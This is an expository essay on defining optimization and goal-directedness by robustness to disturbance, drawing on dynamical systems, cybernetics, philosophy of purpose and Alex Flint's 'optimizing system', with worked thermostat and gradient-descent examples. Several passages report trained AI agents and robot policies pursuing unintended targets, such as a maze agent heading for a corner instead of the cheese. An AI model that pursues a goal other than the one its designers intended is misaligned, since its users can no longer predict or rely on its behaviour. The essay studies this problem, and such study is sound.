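# Defining optimization and goal-directedness by robustness to perturbation

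## States, disturbances and attractors

Definitions of optimization and goal-directedness try to distinguish a system that steers towards an outcome from one that merely arrives there. Under one family of definitions, a steering system reaches the same small set of outcomes from many starting points, even when disturbances knock it off course along the way. The idea has roots in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and in philosophers' accounts of purpose. In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, Alex Flint defined such a system in the essay *The ground of optimization* and called it an "optimizing system".

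AI researchers have a practical reason to want such a definition, because nobody writes down the goals of a trained network. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the network, scores its output and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. An engineer can read every weight without finding a statement of what the network aims at, if it aims at anything.

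For a network that acts in a real or simulated world, the score is usually a reward, a number that the designers' program returns as the network acts. Training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward is part of the training set-up and may not be the network's goal, because the finished network can end up organized around something that merely accompanied reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, but some of the trained networks headed for the corner of the maze even when the cheese was elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it. Watching a network do well in familiar conditions therefore cannot settle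 which goal it has, though changing the conditions might. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), however, takes the position that no objective measurement of goal-directedness is possible.

### A ball in a valley

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule. A state is a list of numbers describing a system at one instant, and the state space is the set of all states the system could be in. A ball on a track through a valley needs two numbers, position and velocity, while a chain of N coupled pendulums, the example in Exploratorium's *The State Space*, needs 2N. The analyst decides which properties matter enough to include, and in the ball's case leaves out its colour.

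If each state has an arrow pointing to the state that comes next, the ball's starting state determines its whole future. Its path through the state space is a trajectory. Friction slows a ball released on either slope until it lies at the bottom with zero velocity. That state is an attractor, which nearby trajectories approach and then stay at. Its basin of attraction consists of every starting state that leads there. The basin depends on velocity as well as position, so a ball at the very bottom that is moving fast enough to clear the rim is outside it. In *Attractors*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen compares attractors to lakes and basins to the land that drains into them. Near a watershed, a tiny difference in where a raindrop lands determines which lake it reaches.

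Many systems never return to their earlier behavior after a disturbance. Without friction, the ball swings forever, to a height that depends on where it started, and a nudge permanently changes the swing. Flint gives the example of a satellite, which has no tendency to move back into its old orbit after a push.

A target set is the small set of states that an analyst says the system is optimizing towards. It often coincides with an attractor, but the analyst chooses it, whereas the system's dynamics determine its attractors. For a ball rolling in a valley with two hollows, each hollow is a separate attractor. If the analyst includes both in the target set, a push that moves the ball from one hollow to the other changes where it ends up, but it still ends up in the target set.

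*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) reviews several measures of robustness, which need not agree. One is the smallest shock that can carry the system out of its basin. Another, basin stability, is the probability that a disturbed state still lies inside the basin, given some distribution of disturbances. Suppose the ball rests one metre from the left rim of its valley and nine metres from the right, and someone picks it up and sets it down at random up to ten metres to either side. The smallest critical shock is one metre, which makes the ball seem fragile, and the basin stability is one half. If the random displacement is limited to half a metre, the basin stability becomes 1, even though the valley is the same. Anyone who calls a system robust has therefore assumed a range of disturbances, and usually a deadline for recovery as well. The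 paper includes a version of basin stability that counts only the states from which the system returns within a set time.

### A thermostat and a timer

Gravity brings the ball back. Other systems return by feedback, in which a sensor measures some variable and the system acts on the difference between the measured and desired values. A regulator keeps a variable within a chosen range, and the standard example is a household thermostat.

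Take an idealized thermostat that removes a fixed share k of the temperature error at each step. Write e_t for the number of degrees by which the room is too cold after t steps. Then

e_(t+1) = e_t − k·e_t = (1 − k)·e_t, and so e_t = (1 − k)^t · e_0.

With k = 0.1 and a room that starts 10 degrees too cold, the error after ten steps is 10 × 0.9^10, or about 3.5 degrees. Someone then opens a window and the room loses 4 degrees. The error jumps to about 7.5 and then shrinks by a tenth per step as before. Eight steps later it is below 3.5 again. The part of the error caused by the disturbance decays at the same rate as the rest, as 4 × 0.9^s after s further steps.

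A timer could replace the thermostat and add heat on a fixed schedule copied from the thermostat's undisturbed run: 1 degree in the first step, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third, and so on. The room with the timer would have the same temperature as the room with the thermostat at every step until the disturbance, after which the two temperatures would differ.

| Step | Either device, no shove | Thermostat, shoved at step 10 | Timer, shoved at step 10 |
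|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 (just after the shove) | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

The timer never corrects for the disturbance, so its room stays 4 degrees colder than planned. Engineers call the timer open-loop and the thermostat closed-loop. An observer could not tell the two devices apart by watching the rooms undisturbed, which is the basic reason for disturbing a system to learn what it is doing. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, makes the same comparison with a car's cruise control set to 65 miles an hour. On a 1 per cent climb, a throttle angle fixed in advance leaves the car 5 miles an hour too slow, while feedback reduces the hill's effect on speed by a factor of 101.

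The error in the formula shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2. Above 1 the room overshoots at every step, and above 2 each overshoot is bigger than the last. A lasting disturbance can also keep the error from reaching zero. If a draught takes 0.2 degrees out of the room at every step, the error settles at 0.2/k, which is 2 degrees when k is 0.1. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, explains that correction in proportion to the error does not on its own force the error to zero, while a term that accumulates past errors can. The basin also has an edge, because on a cold enough night the house loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it. An ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, so the temperature cycles within a narrow band and the attractor is a loop.

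The toy room is simplified in that it keeps all the heat it receives. A real room leaks heat, and the leak alone would slowly erase the disturbance even in the timer's room, so a return to course does not prove that feedback caused it. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn distinguish a merely stable system, which returns without doing any work, from a goal-directed one, which must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. By that standard, the thermostat is goal-directed and the ball is not.

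### Policies and their attractors

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The thermostat's policy is "add k times the error". A trained robot's policy may be a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements.

A policy and its environment together form a dynamical system, in which the state leads to an action and the action leads to the next state. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) analysed this system exactly for agents on an 8-by-8 grid that earned reward only on reaching a goal square. With the goal fixed and exploration switched off, each square has exactly one successor. Because the grid is finite, every trajectory eventually revisits a square, and from then on it repeats. Every start therefore leads to the goal, to a wrong square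 that the agent never leaves, or to a cycle. Dash trained 20 agents with the same reward, network design and learning rule, varying only the random seed. Within the 16 steps allowed, the agents reached their goals from 44 per cent of starts on average, but individual agents ranged from 26 to 67 per cent.

So the reward did not determine the attractors. A definition based on disturbance can identify a target that the designers never intended, which is desirable in the case of the mouse and the corner. But with this definition it is hard to distinguish an agent that aims at a wrong square from one that is stuck there.

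Larger systems show the same mixture of correction and misdirection. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports tests of 17 trained robot policies on tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. In one test, the experimenters disturbed a run and then had the robot replay the actions from an undisturbed run, so its actions no longer depended on what it observed. Across five policies, success rates were 16.8 to 40.8 percentage points lower with replay than when the policy stayed in control, so the policies had been correcting for the disturbance at least partly. Yet when the experimenters moved the target object, high-scoring models still reached for the place where it had usually stood in training.

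### Four things to disturb

"Despite disturbances" can refer to four different changes, and a system may withstand one and fail under another.

| What changes | Ball in a valley | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Release the ball from another spot | Begin with a colder room |
| The state in mid-course | Push the ball as it rolls | Let in a blast of cold air at step 10 |
| The surroundings or rules | Build a wall across the slope | Strip out the insulation |
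| The system's own machinery | Turn the ball into a cube | Jam the gas valve |

In theory, pushing a system in mid-course is equivalent to changing its starting state, provided the state includes everything that affects the future. A ball pushed to a new position and velocity then moves just as if it had been released with them. The equivalence fails when the description of the state leaves something out. With the timer, the outcome depends on the clock as well as the temperature. A room 7.5 degrees too cold at step 0 ends up 2.5 degrees too warm, while one equally cold at step 10 ends up 4 degrees too cold.

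Trained policies carry hidden state of this sort, for instance when they commit to several movements before taking in a new image. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests, a policy named LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs when the experimenters moved the object's target location before the start, but in only 29.2 per cent when they moved it during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3 per cent success when the change came before the start and 60.8 per cent when it came during the run. Testing a policy from many starting states therefore cannot replace disturbing it during a run.

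Changing the surroundings or rules changes the transitions between states, so an attractor can move or vanish even when nothing disturbs the state itself. Morr and colleagues computed this for a simple predator-prey model. As they raised one parameter of the prey's growth, the basin of the state in which both species survive stayed substantial until that state disappeared, so perturbing the populations would have given little warning. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) formally defines the stronger requirement. An attractor and its basin are robust for a family of rules if they remain an attractor and its basin under the other rules in the family. Duration also matters. *One year in a forest* (2026), a field study of robot navigation in subarctic woodland, separates passing disturbances from lasting stress, and changes in the environment from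 changes in the robot's hardware.

Flint uses a self-driving car to illustrate damage to a system's own machinery. The car will still find its way if someone moves it to a different street, but altering a few memory registers that hold critical code may stop it altogether. A trained network's machinery includes its weights. The analyst chooses the boundary between the machinery and its surroundings, so a robot's camera could count as part of either.

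Robustness therefore has to be described separately for each kind of disturbance, and it can vary greatly between them. OpenVLA-OFT, another of the robot policies, succeeded in 94.6 per cent of runs with reworded instructions and in none under one change to how the robot carried out its actions. One also cannot work out the combined effect of two disturbances from their separate effects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on combinations of changes. For one pair, the policies succeeded in 69.6 to 99.2 per cent of runs under either change alone, and in 9.2 to 12.9 per cent under both together.

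## Purpose as persistence under disturbance in cybernetics and philosophy

Scientists long distrusted teleology, or explanation by purpose, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Machines that correct their own errors offered a way around this problem. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

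### Torpedoes, clocks and snakes

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

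Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. They did count a torpedo that homes in on a ship as purposeful, because signals from the ship correct its course. The clock is harder to exclude if purpose is defined in terms of attractors. If the pendulum of a working clock is nudged, it soon returns to its regular swing, so the swing is an attractor.

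Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining error relative to the goal. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. Their example is a snake striking at a frog, too fast for nerve signals from the eyes to correct the movement. The strike runs its course without adjustment, like a timer that heats a room on a fixed schedule. The snake can re-aim if the frog moves before the strike, but it misses if the frog moves during it. The same snake would therefore pass a disturbance test just before the strike and fail it during the strike.

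Feedback can also fail. The paper describes a machine that follows a moving light but overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. The paper compares it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When they bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more. With k = 2.5, the idealized thermostat also overcorrects, and a room 10 degrees too cold becomes 15 degrees too warm and then 22.5 degrees too cold. The thermostat has a sensor, a desired temperature and a correction, but it never reaches the desired temperature, so anyone who identifies goals only by the outcomes a system reliably reaches will find no goal in it.

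In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined adaptive behaviour without requiring an external goal object. An organism survives only if its essential variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, stay within limits, and Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps them there. Purpose then becomes a form of stability, where the target set is the range of values the organism can survive.

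Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to show how such stability could arise without anyone designing the right connections. It had four coupled units, each with a pivoted magnet whose deflection represented an essential variable. When a magnet swung past its limit, a switch in that unit stepped through 25 random settings of its connections until the magnets settled. The four switches together allowed 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that a correction became a push in the wrong direction, the machine would search until it found another stable arrangement, which an ordinary thermostat with reversed wiring cannot do.

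### Many routes to one end

Neither negative feedback nor stability says exactly how a response must relate to the circumstances that it deals with. The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff supplied a condition in *Analytical Biology* (1950), under the name of directive correlation. In one of his examples, an anti-aircraft gun tracks a plane. The plane's course c at one moment affects two things at a later moment: the plane's position, E(c), and the gun's aim, R(c). The goal G is a hit. The aim is directively correlated with the position, with respect to a hit, if over some set of possible courses

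(a) changing c changes both R and E, and

(b) every matched pair R(c), E(c) leads to G, while no mismatched pair R(c), E(c′) does.

Suppose a house loses 1, 2 or 3 kilowatts of heat when the outside temperature is 10, 0 or −10 degrees, and its heater can put out 1, 2 or 3 kilowatts. There are nine possible pairings of loss and output. Only the three equal pairings hold the indoor temperature steady, and a directively correlated heater produces just those three. A heater stuck at 2 kilowatts fails condition (a). The ban on mismatched pairs excludes outcomes that would have happened whatever the system did.

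The condition does not require feedback. A heater that reads only an outdoor thermometer can satisfy it without measuring the room, and so can the snake, if the frog's position before the strike determines both where the frog will be and where the snake aims. However, the correlation then holds only for the disturbances in the chosen set. Opening a window changes the room's heat loss but not the weather, so the outdoor thermometer does not register it.

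The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wanted an analysis of goal-directedness that an observer could apply without knowing the mechanism. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953) he defined the variancy of a behaviour as the collection of all sets of surrounding conditions under which it ends in the goal. Behaviour is plastic if its variancy contains more than one set of conditions, so that different chains of causes lead to the same end. A variancy is much like a basin of attraction, with surroundings in place of starting states. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* later builds a definition of goal-directedness on this idea.

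Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, combined plasticity with persistence in his account of goal-directedness. Tugby (2024) defines both in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it heads for prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it alters its flight when the prey dodges.

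In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel models a system with several variables. Suppose there are three, each with a value of 1, 2 or 3, and the system is in its goal state when all three are equal. If a disturbance moves it from (1,1,1) to (3,1,1), it compensates by moving to (3,3,3). Nagel suggested that a system's degree of "directive organization" increases with the range of disturbances it can compensate for, which is an early version of measuring robustness by the size of a basin.

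### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The 1943 definition implies that the cat has no goal, because there is no second object for it to reach. Braithwaite's analysis has a similar problem, since it requires the behaviour to end in the goal, and many goals are never reached.

The usual reply appeals to what the cat would do. In Tugby's formulation, the cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse when it is true that, if a mouse appeared, the cat would catch it, persisting if necessary. Dynamical systems theory already includes this reply, because a basin of attraction describes what would happen from states the system is not in, and a cat in a house without mice has started outside the basin.

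Making the reply precise is harder. Suppose the owner would offer the cat some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. One can amend the condition to hold the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties fixed, but outside interference could still prevent the catch, as when odd shadows make a hawk miss its prey. Andrew Woodfield considered a condition that excludes obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the condition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

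Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck a glass. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of cases, though critics have asked whether "suitable" makes that proposal empty too. Basin stability also uses a proportion, the probability that a disturbed system is still in its basin. This removes the need to list obstacles, but the analyst must still choose which cases to count. No choice of cases would make the thermostat that overcorrects count as goal-directed, because its error never shrinks.

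Scheffler also objected that one piece of behaviour fits many goals. The cat would go after a mouse or a bowl of cream, and its crouching looks the same either way. Offering both would show which it prefers now, but that may differ from what it was waiting for. Tugby also discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically only wounds, so that its behaviour consistently points to the wrong goal. Dash's grid agents, some of which settled on squares other than the one they were trained to reach, raise the same doubt, but in their case there is no agreed fact about what they were really after.

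Defenders of the behavioural approach can answer part of this complaint by choosing disturbances under which the candidate goals would produce different behaviour. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees, and in normal conditions an observer cannot tell which it regulates. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the furnace stays off and the room cools while the sensor stays warm, which shows that the thermostat regulates the sensor's temperature. William Powers later made this the basis of perceptual control theory, in which organisms control what they perceive. The method works only for goals that someone has thought of and can distinguish by a disturbance.

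Living things often act on a sign of the goal instead of the goal itself. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that markers for goals start and stop goal-directed actions. This partly explains why the cat stays at the hole when the mice have gone, since their smell can keep it there. It also means that the marker is always another candidate for the goal, so the cat may be after the mouse or the smell. Similarly, a network that learned to find cheese by heading for a corner may be after the cheese or the corner.

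### Pendulums, marbles and independent variables

A more basic defect of plasticity and persistence as criteria is that a marble in a bowl meets both, because it reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Flint's definition of an optimizing system accepts them, counting a ball in a valley as one. Nagel thought that accepting such cases would make the concept of goal-directedness superfluous, because it would apply to "well nigh all processes". Bedau rejects the proposal that a stable state counts as a goal only if people take an interest in it. He replies that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about where a marble comes to rest does not give the marble a goal.

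Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others. In the three-variable model, independent variables allow 27 states, only three of which are goal states, so returning to one of those three is an achievement. If a law of nature instead kept the variables equal at all times, only those three states could occur, and the system would be in a goal state without anything having steered it there.

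Gravity pulls a one-kilogram pendulum bob back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees from the vertical and about 3.4 newtons at 20 degrees. The angle, the mass and the strength of gravity determine the force. In the thermostat with k = 0.1, an error of 7.5 degrees produces 0.75 degrees of heating, but if the sensor is disconnected, the same error is compatible with no heating or with 2 degrees of it. Nagel made the same point about the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. If the arms are disconnected from the engine, they can take any spread at any engine speed.

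The requirement is therefore that compensation and disturbance be independent except for the connection the system itself provides. Bedau tests this reading of the requirement and five others.

| What the condition requires | Why it fails, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| Two or more independent variables govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature |
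| Two or more independent restoring forces | Admits a steel bob that swings above a magnet |
| Restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the blood about 90 per cent water |
| Disturbing forces independent of restoring forces | Excludes most working regulators, because they balance the two |
| The same, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | Admits a marble in a bowl, because smashing the bowl ends the balance |
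| No simple, direct causal link between disturbing and restoring forces | Admits a pendulum with enough needless machinery attached |

Nagel has to distinguish laws of nature, which tie the pendulum's force to its angle, from mere arrangements, which tie the governor's arms to the engine. The smashed bowl is a good counterexample because the force on the marble also depends on an arrangement, the curve of the bowl. Equations of motion do not distinguish the two kinds of system either. Near the bottom of a bowl of honey, a marble creeping back loses a fixed share of its displacement in each interval, just as the thermostat removes a fixed share of the error, so a graph of the error over time could describe either one.

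Energy separates these two cases better than independence does. Gravity moves the marble, while a thermostat sets off a furnace that burns fuel. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already excluded passive objects on this ground before they asked about goals. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, so by their rule a gull soaring in search of fish would not be purposeful either.

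Bedau concludes that no condition on the causes is enough to define goal-directedness, and that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl is not goal-directed because it has no value to anything. If an animal sensed its balance with a marble in a bowl-shaped organ, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would benefit the animal and so be part of something goal-directed. This account explains the familiar cases well, but it is less useful for a system whose purposes are unknown. Nobody benefits when a simulated mouse runs to an empty corner, yet an engineer would most like to have predicted that behaviour.

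*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which Nagel leaves open whether the distinction always has an objective basis in how systems are organized. He adds that the same system might often fall on either side of it, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions.

### History and inner representation

Larry Wright distinguished goal-directed behaviour by how it came about. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he held that a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. The marble meets only the first condition, since it rolls because of gravity and the slope, and would do so whether or not rolling led to the bottom. A hunting cat meets both, because evolution and the cat's own experience have preserved stalking for its tendency to catch mice. The account also covers the cat at the empty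 hole, since behaviour can occur because of what it tends to bring about even when it fails on a particular occasion.

Those who ground goals in a system's present organization argue that its history does not determine them. Tugby notes that they would still regard a heat-seeking missile as goal-directed if it had come together by accident. A designer's intentions do not determine a system's goals either. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people, whatever its designer had wanted.

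The disagreement has practical consequences for trained networks, which do have a history of selection. Suppose a network learned to run to the corner because the cheese was usually there. By Wright's formula, it runs to the corner for the sake of the cheese, because reaching cheese brought reward and preserved the behaviour. But if the cheese is moved, the network still runs to the corner. Wright's formula explains why the behaviour exists, but predicting what the network will do in new conditions requires testing how it responds to disturbance.

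Woodfield took a different view in *Teleology* (1976). He argued that, in the central case, having a goal means wanting something and believing that the behaviour will contribute to it. Other systems have goals insofar as they contain states that play a similar part. *Goal attributions in biology* reports a related usage among some researchers of animal behaviour, in whose debate "goal-directed behaviour" means behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal state.

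A representation would settle both of Scheffler's problems, because the cat can represent a mouse that is not there, and can represent a mouse without representing cream. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems do not seem literally to represent anything. Yet even a thermostat has a dial, which serves part of the same function. When the thermostat overcorrects, the room never settles at 20 degrees, but one can still read that target from the dial. For systems that fail in this way, looking inside can reveal a goal that disturbing them would not. Engineers mark dials with numbers, but nobody has marked the weights of a trained network, so an investigator would have to find the part that plays the role of the dial, if there is one, and work out what it stands for.

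Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do but is not reducible to it. This avoids the counterexamples but gives experimenters no new test, because they can detect the property only through what the system does.

### Survival as the source of goals

In *The meaning and origin of goal-directedness* (2023), Heylighen revives the idea of a goal as an attractor, but requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so that a system can hold it only while energy flows through the system. This definition includes a thermostat but not a marble, as did the test that he and Joslyn proposed. He argues that a system with such an attractor will show plasticity, persistence and negative feedback if it compensates for pushes away from the attractor.

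The biologist Daniel McShea argues that a goal-directed system gets its direction from outside, from a larger "field" that surrounds it and guides it back wherever it strays. A bacterium climbing towards food moves within a gradient of dissolved chemicals, and a homing torpedo moves within the sound of its target. This idea can be tested by removing the field and leaving the system unchanged. In evenly mixed broth, the bacterium wanders. The account does not sharply separate bacteria from marbles, since gravity surrounds a marble too, but McShea accepts differences of degree. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) warn against treating questions about purpose as either-or.

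López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, consider the return to an attractor too permissive a test of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The flame and the hurricane also depend on a flow of energy, which makes them awkward for Heylighen's definition too. In their view, the cell differs from the others in the source of its standard of success. A user chooses the temperature a thermostat should hold, whereas a cell must rebuild the parts that keep it going or stop existing. They therefore define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards a system's own viability, and reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate. This definition builds on Ashby's essential variables by requiring the system itself to produce the machinery that protects them.

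Survival alone explains too little of what animals do. It doesn't explain why people finish crosswords, for example. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, respond by applying self-maintenance to behaviour as well as to the body. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They write that a single habit resembles a parasite, but a web of habits that depend on one another has conditions for its own continuation, and an action can succeed or fail by those conditions. Within this web, they treat a goal as a transient attractor. They call behaviour teleological if the system starts an action in relation to a goal, adjusts it to compensate for disturbances, and ends it in a way that makes sense given the goal, by moving on after success, persisting, or giving up.

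The last requirement, that a system register reaching its goal and then stop, is not covered by plasticity or persistence. A thermostat fails it because it never finishes, and a marble fails it because it stops without registering that it has arrived. Unlike most conditions in this debate, this one can also be observed, for example by watching whether an animal stops searching once it has found the food.

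Taken strictly, the organismic accounts imply that present-day trained networks have no goals of their own, because a network does not produce or repair the weights and hardware it depends on. López-Díaz and Gershenson more cautiously describe an internal source of purpose as one diagnostic among several, which does not by itself distinguish every organism from every possible machine. In any case, where a system's standard comes from is a separate question from which outcome the system steers towards.

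Barandiaran and Rama illustrate their account with a mistake described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An infant who has found a toy at place A several times watches someone hide it at place B, but reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama count this as purposeful behaviour and explain the error by saying that the infant's own goals and habits are poorly coordinated. The robot policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made a similar mistake when they reached for the place where an object had usually stood. On the organismic view, the infant fails by its own standard, while the robot fails only by its users' standard. But in both cases, researchers had to move the object to discover that the reach depended on the old location.

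## Flint's definition of an optimizing system

A thing can reliably bring about a result without aiming at it. In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan raised this old problem about purpose against a natural definition of optimization, by which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. His first counterexample, suggested by Abram Demski, was a water bottle's cap. Without the cap the water would probably evaporate or spill, so by this definition the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle. Filan thought the cap was just a rigid object, made by people who wanted the water to stay there.

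One could rule out the cap by excluding anything that is easier to describe as a rigid object than as something pursuing a goal, but this would not rule out Filan's second counterexample, the liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without a liver a person would die and stop earning, so the liver makes its owner's bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do to raise the balance much further. Under the definition, the liver is therefore close to an ideal optimizer of its owner's income, which is absurd.

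Filan worried that a network trained by reward might itself optimize for something other than the reward. He wanted a definition that would let an engineer recognize such a network before running it.

### The definition and its conditions

Alex Flint proposed a different comparison in 2020. Where the older definition compares the world with the system to the world without it, Flint compares what happens to one system from many starting points. In *The ground of optimization*, he calls something an optimizing system if

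(a) from any configuration in one set, the basin of attraction, it tends to evolve towards some member of a smaller set, the target configuration set, and

(b) it keeps tending towards that same target set despite perturbations.

Flint calls a state a "configuration". The system must also be physically closed, meaning that it contains both the thing being optimized and whatever is optimizing it. Flint's example is a crew building a house inside a sealed chamber. The system includes the builders, their food, the power source, the blueprint and the materials. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. A half-built house on its own has no tendency to become a finished one, and Flint requires the whole system to be considered so that nobody mistakes an inert part for the thing that moves towards the target. For the same reason, he describes a computer by the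 physical arrangement of its atoms, including those that store the program, and not only by the number it is working on.

The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin excludes things that just stay as they are. A rock on a beach remains a rock, but there is no wider range of states from which it would become one. Flint also applies the requirement to the universe as a whole, which drifts towards maximum disorder. Almost every arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target set would fill nearly the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

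Condition (b) matters when an analyst describes the system more coarsely than Flint does. Someone who tracks only the number a program is working on cannot represent damage to the program's code as a change of state, and must say separately which kinds of damage the system should survive. The condition can otherwise look redundant, as a reviewer of the essay pointed out, because a system that remains in its basin after a perturbation will by definition still head for the target set. Flint requires robustness to at least one kind of perturbation, not to every kind.

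Taken literally, the definition would exclude everything, since any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and its contents decay. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system tends towards its target up to some time T.

### Computing the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It looks for a value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible, which happens when x² = 2. The program uses gradient descent, the method that engineers also use to train neural networks: it computes the slope of the function at the current estimate and moves the estimate a small distance downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each new estimate is

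x − 0.05 · 4x(x² − 2) = 1.4x − 0.2x³.

Starting from 1, the first step gives 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the estimate soon settles at 1.4142. Flint points out that if someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still find the answer. For example, someone could replace the estimate with 2 just after the third step.

| Step | Undisturbed estimate | Estimate overwritten with 2 after step 3 |
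|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 2.0000 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.2000 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.3344 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.3929 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.4096 |
| 10 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 |

One step from 2 leads to 1.2, the value the undisturbed run reached after its first step, so the disturbed run repeats the same sequence three steps late. Most software cannot recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

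Flint describes the set of starting configurations as those in which the estimate has any value the computer can represent, but the true basin is much smaller. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, it goes to −1.2 and settles at −1.4142, whose square is also 2. If they overwrite it with 0, where the slope is zero, the program stops at once and leaves 0 as the answer. If they overwrite it with 5, it jumps to −18, then to 1,141, then to about −297 million.

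The edge of the basin can be calculated exactly. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studied gradient descent with a fixed step on the function ¼(z² − 1)², which is the same curve on a different scale. To convert, let z = x/√2 and let a be eight times the step size. Hofmann shows that when a is between 0 and 1, the estimate reaches one of the two minima if it starts with

0 < |z| < √(1 + 2/a).

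A step size of 0.05 makes a equal to 0.4, so the limit for x is √2 × √6 = √12, or about 3.46. At exactly √12, one step turns x into −x and the next turns it back. Farther out, every step lands farther from zero than the last. Inside the limit there are isolated exceptions such as √7, which goes to exactly 0 in one step.

Even within this range, a positive starting point can lead to the negative root. Hofmann notes that a step from far enough out crosses zero, which here means from any x above √7, or about 2.65. From 3, the estimate goes to −1.2 and ends at −√2. From 3.4, it goes to −3.10, crosses back to 1.62 and ends at √2. The basins of the two roots therefore alternate in bands near the edge of this range.

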